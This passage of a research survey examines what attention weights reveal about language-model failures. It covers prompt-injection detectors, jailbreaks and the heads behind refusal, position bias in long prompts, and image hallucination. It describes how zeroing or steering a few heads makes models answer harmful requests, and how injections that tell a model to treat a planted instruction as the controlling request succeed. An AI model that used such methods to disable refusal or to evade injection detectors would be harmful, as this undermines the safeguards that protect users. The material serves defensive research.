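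The detector ignores every head whose focus rises under attack, however large or consistent the rise. This discards evidence, but it cannot fully explain the failure, because the detector should still work if the heads it keeps continue to lose focus. In Llama 3, the focus scores of harmless and attacked AgentDojo tasks largely overlapped. An agent has to read the tool result to do its task, so the result may attract a lot of attention even when it is harmless. Kawasaki and Lee blame the length and structure of tool results, though they did not vary length separately.

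Some of the 41.7% may be noise, because a head that doesn't respond to injections would still show a higher average in about half of small samples. When Kawasaki and Lee repeated the comparison on resampled data, the direction of the difference was unstable for about a quarter of the heads, so they avoid interpreting individual heads.

### A learned classifier and its transfer

AttnDA uses the heads that shift in either direction. It multiplies each head's focus score by a weight and adds up the results. Apart from a small correction that keeps the weights stable, the weight is

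w = (attack mean − normal mean) / (attack variance + normal variance).

A head has a large weight if its focus changes a lot between the two groups and varies little within each group. The weight is positive if focus rises under attack and negative if it falls. A high total indicates an injection.

After training on AgentDojo, AttnDA had an average AUROC of 0.94 on held-out AgentDojo tasks, compared with 0.62 for Attention Tracker. When it learned from any of the other datasets, its score on AgentDojo was only 0.62 to 0.65. In Qwen2-1.5B, the weights learned from AgentDojo had a cosine similarity of just 0.06 with those learned from the synthetic sentences, so the useful heads were mostly different. (Heads that help to detect hallucination also vary between datasets and models.)

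A more complex classifier made this worse. In one test on Qwen, Kawasaki and Lee let the classifier account for correlations between all heads. Its score rose from 0.88 to 0.92 on AgentDojo but fell from 0.84 to 0.41 on InjecAgent. The classifier had probably learned peculiarities of a small training set.

Detectors that read attention nevertheless transferred better to new datasets than the alternative Kawasaki and Lee tested, a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state at the final token. Across the 12 pairs of different training and test datasets, AUROC averaged 0.79 for AttnDA, 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.58 for the hidden-state classifier. The hidden-state classifier had scored 0.99 on both deepset and LLMail-Inject when trained and tested on the same dataset. Kawasaki and Lee suspect that hidden states carry more information about particular words, which a classifier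 can memorize.

This comparison covers only one layer and one kind of classifier. Gupta and Tembey applied a hidden-state probe trained on AgentDojo to a new set of prompts. On Qwen3.6, its AUROC was 0.836, compared with 0.794 for Attention Tracker, and on Gemma 4 it was 0.683, compared with 0.707. Some hidden-state detectors can therefore transfer about as well as one that reads attention.

Detectors can also use much more of the attention map. Jia and colleagues trained a classifier on the attention from the untrusted text to the instruction, in every head and layer. It made almost no errors on unseen applications from the same benchmark. Its training data included harmless instructions, such as a grammar tool's advice to use shorter sentences, so it could learn to distinguish them from attacks. On another benchmark, the better version of the classifier missed 4% to 10% of conflicts between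 a user's request and the system's rules. This suggests that Attention Tracker does poorly on direct injections partly because of how it summarizes the weights, and that the weights contain more information than its summary captures.

### Injections that the model ignores

Qin and colleagues found that Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 1.000 for all six models they tested on tasks without tools, such as translation and summarization. In a sentiment-classification task, Qwen3-8B ignored 322 of 500 injections with the least protective prompt and all 500 with either of the two most protective ones. Attention Tracker flagged every injection the model ignored. Qwen3-8B could therefore ignore an injection even when its attention shifted enough to trigger the detector.

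BASIS, the detector that Qin and colleagues propose, has separate classifiers for the presence of an injection and for obedience. For Qwen3-8B, the first typically uses about 10 heads, while the second uses 100 to 300, and the two sets are largely different. Among the heads in the obedience classifier, positive and negative coefficients are about equally common. In many of them, more attention to the user's instruction counts as a sign that the model will obey the attacker, which does not fit a simple account of distraction. (A coefficient can have a different sign from the head's own trend when heads are correlated.)

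Gupta and Tembey obtained results more favourable to the distraction account. They compared 1,000 harmless prompts with 2,000 attacks on each of two newer models, and scored obeyed and ignored attacks separately. PIShield, the second detector in the table, is a hidden-state probe trained to recognize injected prompts.

| AUROC | Qwen3.6, obeyed | Qwen3.6, ignored | Gemma 4, obeyed | Gemma 4, ignored |
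|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was much better than PIShield at detecting attacks that worked, but worse at detecting those that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for both PIShield and the model to detect, so the model refuses it. Raw attention weights leave out Qwen3.6's gates, but they still predicted well whether the model would obey an injection.

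The obeyed and ignored attacks also differed in wording. To obtain more successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey rewrote failed ones by adding a sentence that told the model to treat the planted instruction as the controlling request, and kept only the rewrites that worked. These rewrites make up 234 of the 569 obeyed attacks on Gemma. The added sentence could have both attracted attention and made the attack more persuasive. On Qwen, only 53 of the 800 obeyed attacks were rewrites, so the added sentence cannot explain most of the difference there. Gupta and Tembey note that length, source and type of attack could still contribute.

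### Detection without an explanation of obedience

These tests support using attention to detect injections in short prompts, and in agent tasks if the detector was trained on similar tasks. In Gupta and Tembey's tests, attention also helped predict which attacks would succeed. None of the studies changed a model's attention, so they do not establish that the shift in attention causes a model to follow injected instructions.

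A model must get information from a planted command to obey it, but not necessarily through the selected heads. An earlier layer might recognize the text as an instruction, and the selected heads might then attend to it while other heads carry out the command. Researchers could test this by taking prompts where the model obeys and setting the selected heads' attention to what it was on a harmless version, without altering the rest of the model. If the model obeyed just as often, the shift in attention would be a symptom of the attack. Gupta and Tembey leave such interventions to future work.

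A small case study suggests that the amount of attention does not fully explain how well a warning protects against prompt injection. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) tested an automatic grader on student answers containing commands to award full marks. Three warnings to the grader all reduced its attention to one such command, but some worked much better than others, and the warning that received more attention did not always work better. The study attributes the best warning's advantage to its position and wording. However, it averaged attention over all heads and layers, so it could have missed a change in the few heads that mattered.

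## Refusal and jailbreaks: attention patterns compared with interventions

Developers teach language models to refuse harmful requests, for example by training them on sample answers that begin "I can't help with that". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer such a request anyway, often by surrounding it with other text. Researchers usually report the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. Some count every answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, and others use a second model to judge the answers.

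A common explanation of jailbreaks is that the model complies because it attends too little, or too diffusely, to the harmful words. Li, Jiang and Wei (2025), in *DETAM*, call this focus loss. They suggest that training for helpfulness teaches a model to attend to every instruction, while safety requires it to concentrate on the request and ignore the surrounding text. This explanation is causal, so if it is right, giving the request more attention should bring the refusal back.

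### Claims about variance

A more specific claim is that a jailbreak lowers the variance of the attention scores across a prompt, so that no harmful word stands out. *Dagger Behind Smile* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2025) computes its "attention scores" with contrastive input erasure, which measures how removing each word changes the model's preference between two outputs, so the scores are not attention weights.

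A claim about the variance of actual attention weights would have to control for prompt length, because jailbreaks usually make a prompt longer, which by itself lowers the variance. Researchers should therefore compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones, and with harmless prompts of the same length and format.

Attention sinks are a second problem. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) lists tokens' attention scores, scaled so that the average token scores 1. The marker that opens the system prompt scores about 1,042, and the next-highest score listed is 19. Once squared, the marker's score is about 2,900 times the next-highest, so the variance will mostly measure attention to the marker unless researchers leave it out. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) takes a similar precaution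 with images, excluding the weight that a special classification token gives to itself before computing variance across the image tokens.

Researchers must also specify whether they are measuring variation across tokens or across prompts. *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (2022) uses "attention variability", which measures how much a head's weights change from one input to another. A head that gives the first token 90% of its weight in every prompt has high variance across tokens but almost no variability across prompts.

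Even a carefully measured fall in variance would not show that the harmful words lost attention. Suppose a head's weight on the opening marker drops from 90% to 50%, while its weight on a harmful word rises from 1% to 5%. The variance falls, although the harmful word gets five times as much attention. A test of the explanation has to measure the attention on the harmful words and, as with any claim about influence, include their value vectors.

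### Giving the request more attention

DETAM is a defence that changes attention directly, which makes it a better test of the focus-loss account than a heatmap. To choose heads, Li, Jiang and Wei compare each head's attention to the request with its attention to the surrounding jailbreak text as the model writes its answer:

score = (mean weight on request − mean weight on jailbreak text) / mean weight on request.

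Li, Jiang and Wei then compare the average score for jailbreaks that the model refused with the average for those that worked, and select the heads with a large enough difference. The selection uses only attention weights. Most heads with a clear difference favoured the request more when the model refused, as the focus-loss account predicts. (The paper's method section and its later analysis give opposite signs for the selected heads.)

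For each new prompt, DETAM first uses a language model to find the user's core request. It then raises the selected heads' attention to that request while the model generates the first few tokens of its answer, where refusals usually begin. The table gives the share of answers without a refusal phrase.

| Model and test | No defence | DETAM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, average of five attacks | 46.0% | 1.2% |
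| Vicuna-13B, average of five attacks | 81.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, varied attacks from WildJailbreak | 18.5% | 10.0% |
| Vicuna-13B, varied attacks from WildJailbreak | 76.5% | 26.5% |

The choice of heads accounts for only part of these large effects. On Llama-3-8B, DETAM reduced the success rate of one attack from 96% to 4% using heads selected in Llama-2. With random heads, the rate still fell to 22%, so about four-fifths of the improvement did not require the selected heads. Extra attention to the request apparently helps in many heads, including those whose attention did not clearly distinguish refusals from failures.

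The evidence is mixed on whether DETAM also made the model more likely to refuse in general. It raised Llama-2's refusal rate from 32% to 66.4% on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, but lowered it from 92.3% to 85.7% on ORBench-Hard, a similar but harder set.

It is also unclear exactly how DETAM changes the attention weights. Li and colleagues write that it multiplies the request's weights by a factor, set to 5 in the main tests, and rescales all weights to sum to 1. But their printed formula multiplies entries of the causal mask, which hides later tokens. In a standard mask, the entries for visible tokens are zero, so multiplying them by 5 changes nothing, and the software must do something other than what the formula describes.

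If the intervention works as the text describes, it also takes weight from sinks. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a sink, 16% to the jailbreak text and 4% to the request. Multiplying the request's weight by 5 and rescaling gives 69%, 14% and 17%. The sink loses 11 percentage points and the jailbreak text only 2. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the weight on tokens with substantial value vectors rises from 20% to 31%, so the head's total output may grow. The model might refuse because the head attends less to the jailbreak text, or because a head that used to have little output now has more.

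DETAM is good evidence that attention to a request can affect refusal, but weaker evidence that jailbreaks succeed by reducing that attention. A large enough increase in attention to the request could restore refusal even if the jailbreak had worked some other way.

### Choosing heads by output or effect

Five other studies chose heads without relying on raw attention weights. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) and *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) chose them by changing heads and measuring how the model's predictions or internal representations responded.

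The other three papers chose heads by how far each head's output points toward or away from refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) used a "refusal direction", the average residual stream on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a linear classifier to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers.

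| Study | Heads chosen by | Change to the heads | Share of harmful answers | Comparison with other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Effect | Even out one head's attention | Llama-2-7B: 4% to 64%; Vicuna-7B: 27% to 55% | Most single heads had little effect |
| Huang and colleagues | Output | Zero the outputs of up to 200 heads | Large rises in four models | None reported |
| Yin, Leong and colleagues | Output | Zero the outputs of "3%" of heads | Falls below 10% | None reported |
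| Deng and colleagues | Effect | Strengthen heads that support refusal and counter heads that oppose it | Llama-2-7B: 26% to 11%; Qwen2.5-7B: 36% to 9% | Random heads: 24% and 30% |
| Yin, Han and Li | Output | Push outputs away from refusal | Llama-3-8B: 0% to 99.5%; Llama-2-7B: 0% to 83.7% | Random heads: 4.0% and 10.2% |

These experiments show that changing a fairly small set of attention heads can greatly change how often a model refuses. They mostly use models from 2023 to 2025, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

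In 2024, Zhou and colleagues changed each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2 individually and found that only a few mattered, one of which had a strikingly large effect. In another experiment, they replaced the attention parameters of a refusal-trained model with those from before its refusal training, and the model still refused almost as often. Refusal training therefore seems to have relied largely on existing attention patterns and made its essential changes elsewhere in the network.

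### How concentrated refusal is

Huang and colleagues argue that refusal depends on too few heads. For each of 50 harmful requests, they scored the heads of four models and zeroed the highest-ranked ones. Harmful answers increased substantially after they zeroed a moderate number of heads. Their score uses the absolute size of a head's output along the refusal direction, so a head that pushes against refusal ranks as high as one that pushes equally hard for it.

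A loss of refusal is hard to distinguish from general damage without random heads for comparison. With 200 of its heads zeroed, Qwen-7B answered 46% of the requests with statements that the user's meaning was unclear. Huang and colleagues interpret these answers as confusion rather than a recovery of safety.

They also tried to spread refusal across more heads. During additional training on refusals, they switched off a random half of the heads at each step so that the model could not depend on any particular few. Before this training, four attacks produced harmful answers 38% to 100% of the time. Afterwards, the rate was 4% or less in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and attack. The other two rates were 8% and 21%, both in Qwen2-7B. The refusal rate for harmless requests changed by less than 3 percentage points.

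When Huang and colleagues zeroed heads, harmful answers also increased more slowly in the retrained models than in the originals, which supports their account. But the originals had not received the extra refusal training. A comparison with a model given the same training with all its heads switched on would show how much of the benefit came from spreading refusal across heads.

### Models that register harm and still comply

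The focus-loss account suggests that a model complies because the harmful words do not affect it enough. Yin, Leong and colleagues found a different pattern in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their classifier gave high refusal scores during the reasoning, about as high as in safer models, but the scores dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They call this drop the refusal cliff, and it mainly affected models that often gave harmful answers.

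They then passed each head's output at the cliff through the classifier separately and found a small group of heads that lowered the refusal score. Zeroing "3%" of heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. For comparison, two of the models originally gave harmful answers to about 32% of the direct requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set. The paper is unclear about whether the 3% refers to all heads or only those that suppress refusal. In a model with 1,024 heads, the first would be about 31 heads and the second perhaps only one or two.

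The classifier may also partly detect harmful topics, because its examples of refusals came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary conversations. The cliff could then reflect lost information about the topic at tokens that only format the text. However, safer models had little or no cliff at the same tokens, and zeroing the heads changed the answers as well as the classifier's scores. The lack of a comparison with random heads is a more serious problem. Yin, Leong and colleagues also warn that a head may have several functions and that models can partly repair the effect of an ablation.

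Yin, Han and Li found related evidence in ordinary chat models by comparing harmful requests that Llama-2 and Llama-3 refused with successful jailbroken versions of the same requests. The outputs of about 20 heads per model, mostly in early layers, pointed less toward refusal in the jailbroken version. The outputs of a similar number of heads, mostly in middle layers, pointed more toward refusal even though the model complied.

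To find the source of this difference, Yin, Han and Li multiplied each token's attention weight by its value vector's component along the refusal direction. The harmful words contributed little in either group, with medians within 0.15 standard deviations of zero. The jailbreak text contributed about −1.5 standard deviations in the first group and +1.5 in the second. Some difference between the groups was certain because the researchers had sorted the heads by whether each head's output fell or rose. The new finding is that nearly all of the difference came from the jailbreak text.

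Attention to the jailbreak text pushed some heads' outputs away from refusal and others toward it, depending on the value vectors. An attention heatmap could not have shown this difference. Low attention to the harmful words might still explain why they contributed so little, but it cannot explain why the jailbreak text had opposite effects in different heads.

The models' internal activations also still contained signs of harm. On one set of attacks against Gemma-2B, a detector based on these activations had a macro-F1 of 0.976, where 1 is perfect. Using the model's own refusals as the detector gave only 0.270 on the same set.

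Pushing the first group's outputs away from refusal made Llama-3 answer almost every request that it had refused. Yin, Han and Li conclude that this change is sufficient to produce harmful answers, but they explicitly do not claim that all real jailbreaks work this way. The comparison with random heads is helpful but imperfect because the size of the push depends on each head's output matrix and layer, so the selected heads may have received larger pushes than the random ones.

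### Recognizing harm and refusing

Deng and colleagues studied a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue a text. They used activation patching to find ten influential heads, then zeroed them one at a time. They called a head a safety head if zeroing it increased harmful answers, and a continuation head if zeroing it decreased them.

They write that, in the patching step, they copied each head's output from the jailbreak run into a run where the model refused, but their score would then be highest for heads that had no effect. The score makes sense only if they copied outputs in the other direction. The evidence for the chosen heads is still fairly strong, because neither the zeroing test nor the later comparison with random heads depends on the score's direction. The experiments cover only how answers begin, because answers were limited to 32 tokens.

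Another test of the safety heads reversed the usual responses, so the model had to accept harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. In Llama-2, zeroing the safety heads reduced the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%, so these heads seem to help it recognize harm. In Qwen2.5, zeroing them changed nothing, but multiplying their outputs by five reduced the share from 97.1% to 44.6%, apparently because stronger safety heads made the model refuse even when the test required it to accept.

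A safety head may help a model recognize a harmful request, or help it refuse once it has recognized one. Attention to the harmful words is more obviously relevant to recognition. A head that helps the model refuse could attend to a later token, such as one at the end of the prompt, where earlier heads have already stored information about the request.

### Why ablation and redirection disagree

Zhou and colleagues used two interventions on Llama-2. One made a head give every available token the same attention weight. The other left the attention weights alone and shrank the head's output almost to zero. When they chose heads for a whole set of harmful requests, the first intervention raised the share of harmful answers by an average of 68 percentage points on one set, and the second raised it by 2. When they chose heads separately for each request, the increases were 46 and 22 points.

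They conclude that safety heads extract important information from the prompt, and that a head with equal attention weights can no longer do this. But shrinking a head's output also removes that information. If losing it were enough to cause harmful answers, both interventions should have had a large effect, unless other heads compensated. The two methods also ranked mostly different heads highest, so part of the gap may come from changing different heads.

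Sinks are another possible explanation. In the earlier four-token web-page example, removing the head's output takes away only a short vector, of length 0.098, but equal weights would make that output about ten times as long, at 1.02. Later layers would then receive a large vector that this head does not normally produce. Other heads might be able to replace missing information but not to cancel a misleading vector. Zhou and colleagues did not report the outputs' lengths before and after the change, so this explanation remains untested.

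Attention patterns and interventions can also disagree when heads are selected by attention. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, found that removing heads that attend strongly to a safety prompt barely changed refusals. Those heads could still matter, because a model may not need what a head adds to refuse an ordinary harmful request, but may still fail if the head adds something else.

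## Repeated tokens, long documents and images: failures tested by changing attention

Researchers have also changed attention, or the formation of sinks, to correct failures unrelated to refusal. Some language models cannot keep repeating a word, many overlook facts in the middle of a long prompt, and models that read images sometimes describe objects that are not there. Reducing one of these failures supports the proposed cause only if the intervention changes little else.

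### Repeating a word

When users ask them to repeat a single word many times, some models eventually produce unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to the circuit that creates the first-token sink. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, repeated tokens receive about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence.

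The circuit has to detect the first token. In Llama 2, first-layer heads tend to attend to any token except the one they are updating. The first token can attend only to itself, so the heads' output there differs from their output at other positions. One or two neurons (single units of a feed-forward network) in an early layer respond to this difference by adding a very large vector to the token's residual stream. Later layers then attend heavily to that token.

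When a word is repeated many times, the first layer's attention output for the later copies is almost what it would be if the word were the first token. All copies have the same value vector in that layer, because the model's positional encoding affects only queries and keys. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 10 other words and 490 copies of "the", the copies receive 98% of the weight, so the output is close to that of a single "the" on its own. Yona and colleagues prove that the last copy's representation approaches that of the word alone as the number of copies grows. The copies became sinks after about 450 repetitions in Llama-1-7B and about 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

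Yona and colleagues tested the neurons' role by zeroing them in Llama 2 while it processed 1,200 repetitions. The norms of the residual streams fell sharply for both the first token and the copies. Their proposed repair leaves the first token alone, because the model still needs its ordinary sink, and holds the neuron at a normal value everywhere else. In their examples, the repaired model keeps repeating the word where the original drifted, but they give no success rate.

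The side effects were small. On five standard benchmarks, Llama 2's scores changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 points. Mistral-7B-Instruct lost between 0.48 and 1.11 points on each, and Llama 1 lost 1.83 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, though Mistral's consistent losses suggest slight harm to its performance.

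There is strong evidence that these neurons turn repeated tokens into sinks. The account also correctly predicted that different words would activate the neurons if the same first-layer head handled them. It is less certain that the extra attention causes the drift. The repair removes a huge vector from the copies' residual streams, which changes their value vectors as well as their keys. If the copies' value vectors shrink as a first token's usually do, later heads may stop passing on information about which word to repeat. Researchers could separate these effects by leaving the neurons active and blocking attention to the extra copies.

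Yona and colleagues also found that some words, such as "dust", did not become sinks in Llama 2 however often they appeared, and that the behaviour of the first attention layer was specific to that model. Ran-Milo and colleagues showed that GPT-2 identifies its first token through a learned positional vector. A repair designed for Llama 2 may therefore not work on GPT-2.

### Documents in the middle of a long prompt

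In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that models answered questions about a set of documents best when the relevant document came first or last, and worst when it was in the middle. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, looked for the cause in the attention weights. They gave Vicuna-7B 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and averaged the attention each document received across its tokens and the model's heads and layers. Documents near the beginning and end received the most attention, even after the researchers shuffled them. The first-token sink does not directly explain this, because each prompt opened with the question rather than a document.

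Hsieh and colleagues modelled the attention to a document d at position k as

attention(d, k) = relevance(d) + bias(k) + noise.

They estimated the bias by putting the same dummy document at each position and recording the attention it received. Subtracting the dummy's attention from a real document's attention at the same position gives the calibrated attention. Suppose the first document has a mean weight of 0.010 and a relevant one in the middle has 0.006, while the dummy gets 0.009 and 0.003 in those positions. The calibrated values are 0.001 and 0.003, so the relevant document now ranks higher.

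When the relevant document was in the middle, raw attention ranked it among the top three of 20 in 20.5% of cases, little better than the 15% expected by chance. Calibrated attention did so in 68.3%. The weights therefore contained information about relevance that the position bias had hidden.

Hsieh and colleagues then changed the weights while the model wrote its answer. They kept the total attention on the documents the same but divided it among them according to calibrated attention. With two 7B models and two datasets, this raised accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points when the relevant document was in the middle. Across all positions, it helped in 22 of 24 settings.

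This experiment shows that attention to documents affects the answer, but it does not isolate the effect of position bias. The new weights remove the bias and also concentrate attention, by an adjustable amount, on documents that seem relevant. This might help even a model without position bias. A cleaner test would subtract only the bias and leave the rest of the attention pattern unchanged. Hsieh and colleagues say that the root cause of the bias is unclear and that it may be useful in some tasks.

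### Later tests of position bias

More recent papers disagree about what causes the bias. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it mathematically for an untrained transformer with random weights. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes it to training on tasks that require a model to recall both early and recent material, and reports that attention sinks strengthen the preference for early material. Both explanations could be partly correct.

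Models do not always do worst on material in the middle of the input. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) tested six models and found this weakness strongest when the input filled no more than half of the context window, the most text a model can take in. With longer inputs, accuracy on early material also fell, so only material near the end kept an advantage. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that positional bias also varies with the model and task. It cites a 2025 study by Cuconasu and colleagues, who found the bias marginal in practical document search because it affects distracting passages as well as relevant ones.

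*Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of another way to correct attention for position. An automated research system designed and ran the experiment, which sorted about 166 documents by the attention they received, put those with the most attention last and then asked for an answer. The table gives the accuracy of two models based on Llama 2.

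| Method | Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One sort by raw attention | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One sort by corrected attention | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five sorts by raw attention | 95.5% | 70.7% |

In the first model, raw attention already moved the relevant document almost to the end, so the correction could improve little. In the second, the correction closed only 37% of the gap between sorting once and sorting five times, even though the system had chosen its settings on the test data. Position bias therefore seems to be only one of several reasons why raw attention ranked documents badly in that model. Sorting changes the prompt, not the attention weights, so the experiment cannot establish whether biased weights caused the wrong answers.

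### Finding a fact and using it

A model may also find a fact but fail to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the facts needed for a problem at the start of a prompt, the question at the end and irrelevant text in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question. With 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word, but its accuracy on these problems was 24.2% lower than with short prompts.

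Du and colleagues then blocked all attention to the irrelevant text. If that text did harm by taking attention away from the facts, accuracy should have recovered. It still fell, by the amounts shown in the table.

| Task | Llama 3, short prompt | Change with 30,000 blocked tokens | Mistral, short prompt | Change with 30,000 blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list | 97.0% | −50.0 | 66.0% | −34.0 |
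| School mathematics | 86.1% | −19.6 | 64.5% | −15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8% | −21.1 | 53.8% | −11.8 |
| Writing code | 57.3% | −50.0 | 34.8% | −7.9 |

Competition from the irrelevant text cannot explain these losses, but a position bias could. The blocked tokens keep their positions, so the facts are still 30,000 tokens from the question. Attention scores in these models depend on distance, so the facts may have received less weight than in a short prompt.

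To control for distance, Du and colleagues put the facts directly before the question and up to 30,000 spaces before both. Accuracy still fell by as much as 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, but the model could attend to the spaces in this version. Neither experiment removes both the distance and the competition for attention. Removing both would make the prompt almost the same as a short one, except that any opening tokens, including the attention sink, would be farther away.

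The recitation test is also limited because a model that can recite a fact on request may not retrieve it while solving a problem. Du and colleagues got better results when they had the model recite the relevant text and then answer from a new, short prompt. On school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of irrelevant text, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The new prompt both shortened the distance to the relevant text and removed the competing text, so the gain could come from either change. Larger models were often less sensitive to length. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors on the addition task even with 30,000 spaces.

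In systems that search for documents before answering, the necessary fact may never reach the model, and changing the model's attention cannot correct that. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) found that length and position affected all three models it tested with controlled prompts. But on realistic questions that required several documents, the failures were consistent with the search missing some of those documents.

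### Sinks among image tokens

A vision-language model converts an image into tokens that represent small patches, then passes them to a language model together with the text. Such models sometimes mention objects that are not in the image. Researchers call this object hallucination and often attribute it to too little attention to the image.

Some of the attention to the image goes to sinks. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that certain image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, mostly from the background, receive high attention regardless of the word the model is processing. Their residual streams have extreme values in the same entries as the sink at the opening token. By weighted value norm, these tokens add much less than other image tokens. When Kang and colleagues blocked the text's attention to them, performance barely changed, whereas blocking the same number of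 randomly chosen image tokens caused a large drop. This is good evidence that the sinks carry little information the model needs about the image.

Kang and colleagues treat attention to sinks as a surplus that could go to other tokens. Their method selects heads that give at least 20% of their attention to the image and direct enough of that to ordinary image tokens. In these heads, it moves 60% of the attention on every sink, including text sinks, to the ordinary image tokens in proportion to their existing weights. The table gives the percentage of captions that mentioned an object not in the image and the percentage of answers to a question set called MMHal-Bench that contained a hallucination.

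| Model | Captions, before | Captions, after | Answers, before | Answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.0 | 43.2 | 51.0 | 45.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20.6 | 17.3 | 44.3 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.5 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 43.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 32.4 | 31.8 | 43.9 | 42.7 |

All these figures improved, but most of the gains are small. Qwen2-VL's separate quality score on MMHal-Bench rose much more, from 2.41 to 4.09, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of only 0.6 points in hallucinated answers.

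Like the jailbreak defence DETAM, the method may also increase the size of heads' outputs. Suppose a head gives 50% of its attention to a text sink, 20% to image sinks, 20% to ordinary image tokens and 10% to ordinary text. The method moves 42 percentage points from the sinks to the ordinary image tokens, which end up with 62%. If the sinks' value vectors are near zero, the weight on tokens that contribute something rises from 30% to 72%, and the head's output vector could more than double in length.

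Extra attention alone cannot explain the improvement, because the effect depends on which tokens receive it. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about objects, LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 score rose from 85.9 to 86.5 when the extra attention went to image tokens but fell to 70.3 when it went to text. These results support the view that some heads can make better use of the image, but they do not establish that a lack of image attention caused the original hallucinations.

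When Kang and colleagues applied the method to every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored 0.0 on all three benchmarks they tried. Blocking the image sinks had done almost no harm, but the model evidently needed many of its heads to keep attending to some kind of sink, probably because this kept the heads' output small.

### Attention to real and absent objects

On average, LLaVA-1.5-7B attends less to the image when it names absent objects than when it names real ones. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found that this difference comes from the order in which the model mentions objects. Attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, and absent objects tend to appear later. At most positions, the model attended to the image at least as much when naming absent objects as when naming real ones. The lower average therefore doesn't show that models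 hallucinate because they attend too little to the image.

Averaging across positions can reverse the comparison between real and absent objects. In a hypothetical example, real objects receive image attention of 0.30 early in a caption and 0.10 late in it, while absent objects receive slightly more, 0.32 and 0.12. If 80% of the real objects but only 20% of the absent ones come early, the averages are 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for absent ones. Repetition has a similar effect, because models attend more to the image when they first mention an object and repeat real objects more often. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and absent objects largely disappeared.

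Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, also found no systematic difference in attention between real and absent objects in layers 20 to 27 of the same model. They then covered the image patches that had received the most attention for each absent object and had the model describe the image again. About two-thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared. These objects often came from ambiguous patches, such as a round, ceramic-like area that the model had called a bowl. For the third that remained, the model's attention moved to other patches. Wang and colleagues attribute these remaining hallucinations to expectation, as when a model mentions a microwave because the picture shows a kitchen.

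Covering image patches tests their influence better than measuring attention does, because covering them removes their content. But any change to an image can alter a long description, so the test also needs a comparison with covering random patches. Equal average attention doesn't prove that more attention would be useless, since a model might need extra visual evidence to overcome a strong expectation.

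A model can also attend to the right place and still give the wrong answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that the deep layers of vision-language models often attend to the relevant part of an image even when the answer is wrong. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) similarly reports that when Qwen2.5-VL-7B was shown altered pictures, such as a familiar flag or logo with a changed detail, it attended to the detail but answered from memory.

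Attention weights can also mislead inside the image encoder. *Focus Matters* (2026) changed the value vectors of image tokens in the encoder and found that hallucination was particularly sensitive to tokens with low attention. The language model attended more to the image after this change, so higher image attention can result from better visual information as well as cause better answers.

### When more image attention does not help

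PAI, an earlier method, directly increases attention to image tokens. Zohrabi and colleagues ran it on three models and compared it with HaloProbe, their own detector, which chooses between drafts without changing the model's attention. The table gives the percentage of captions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. Greedy decoding writes the most likely token at each step, and beam search compares several drafts.

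| Model | Greedy, unchanged | Greedy, PAI | Beam search, unchanged | Beam search, PAI | Beam search, HaloProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6 | 34.5 | 52.0 | 33.5 | 25.2 |
| Shikra | 53.0 | 49.9 | 44.2 | 48.0 | 19.6 |
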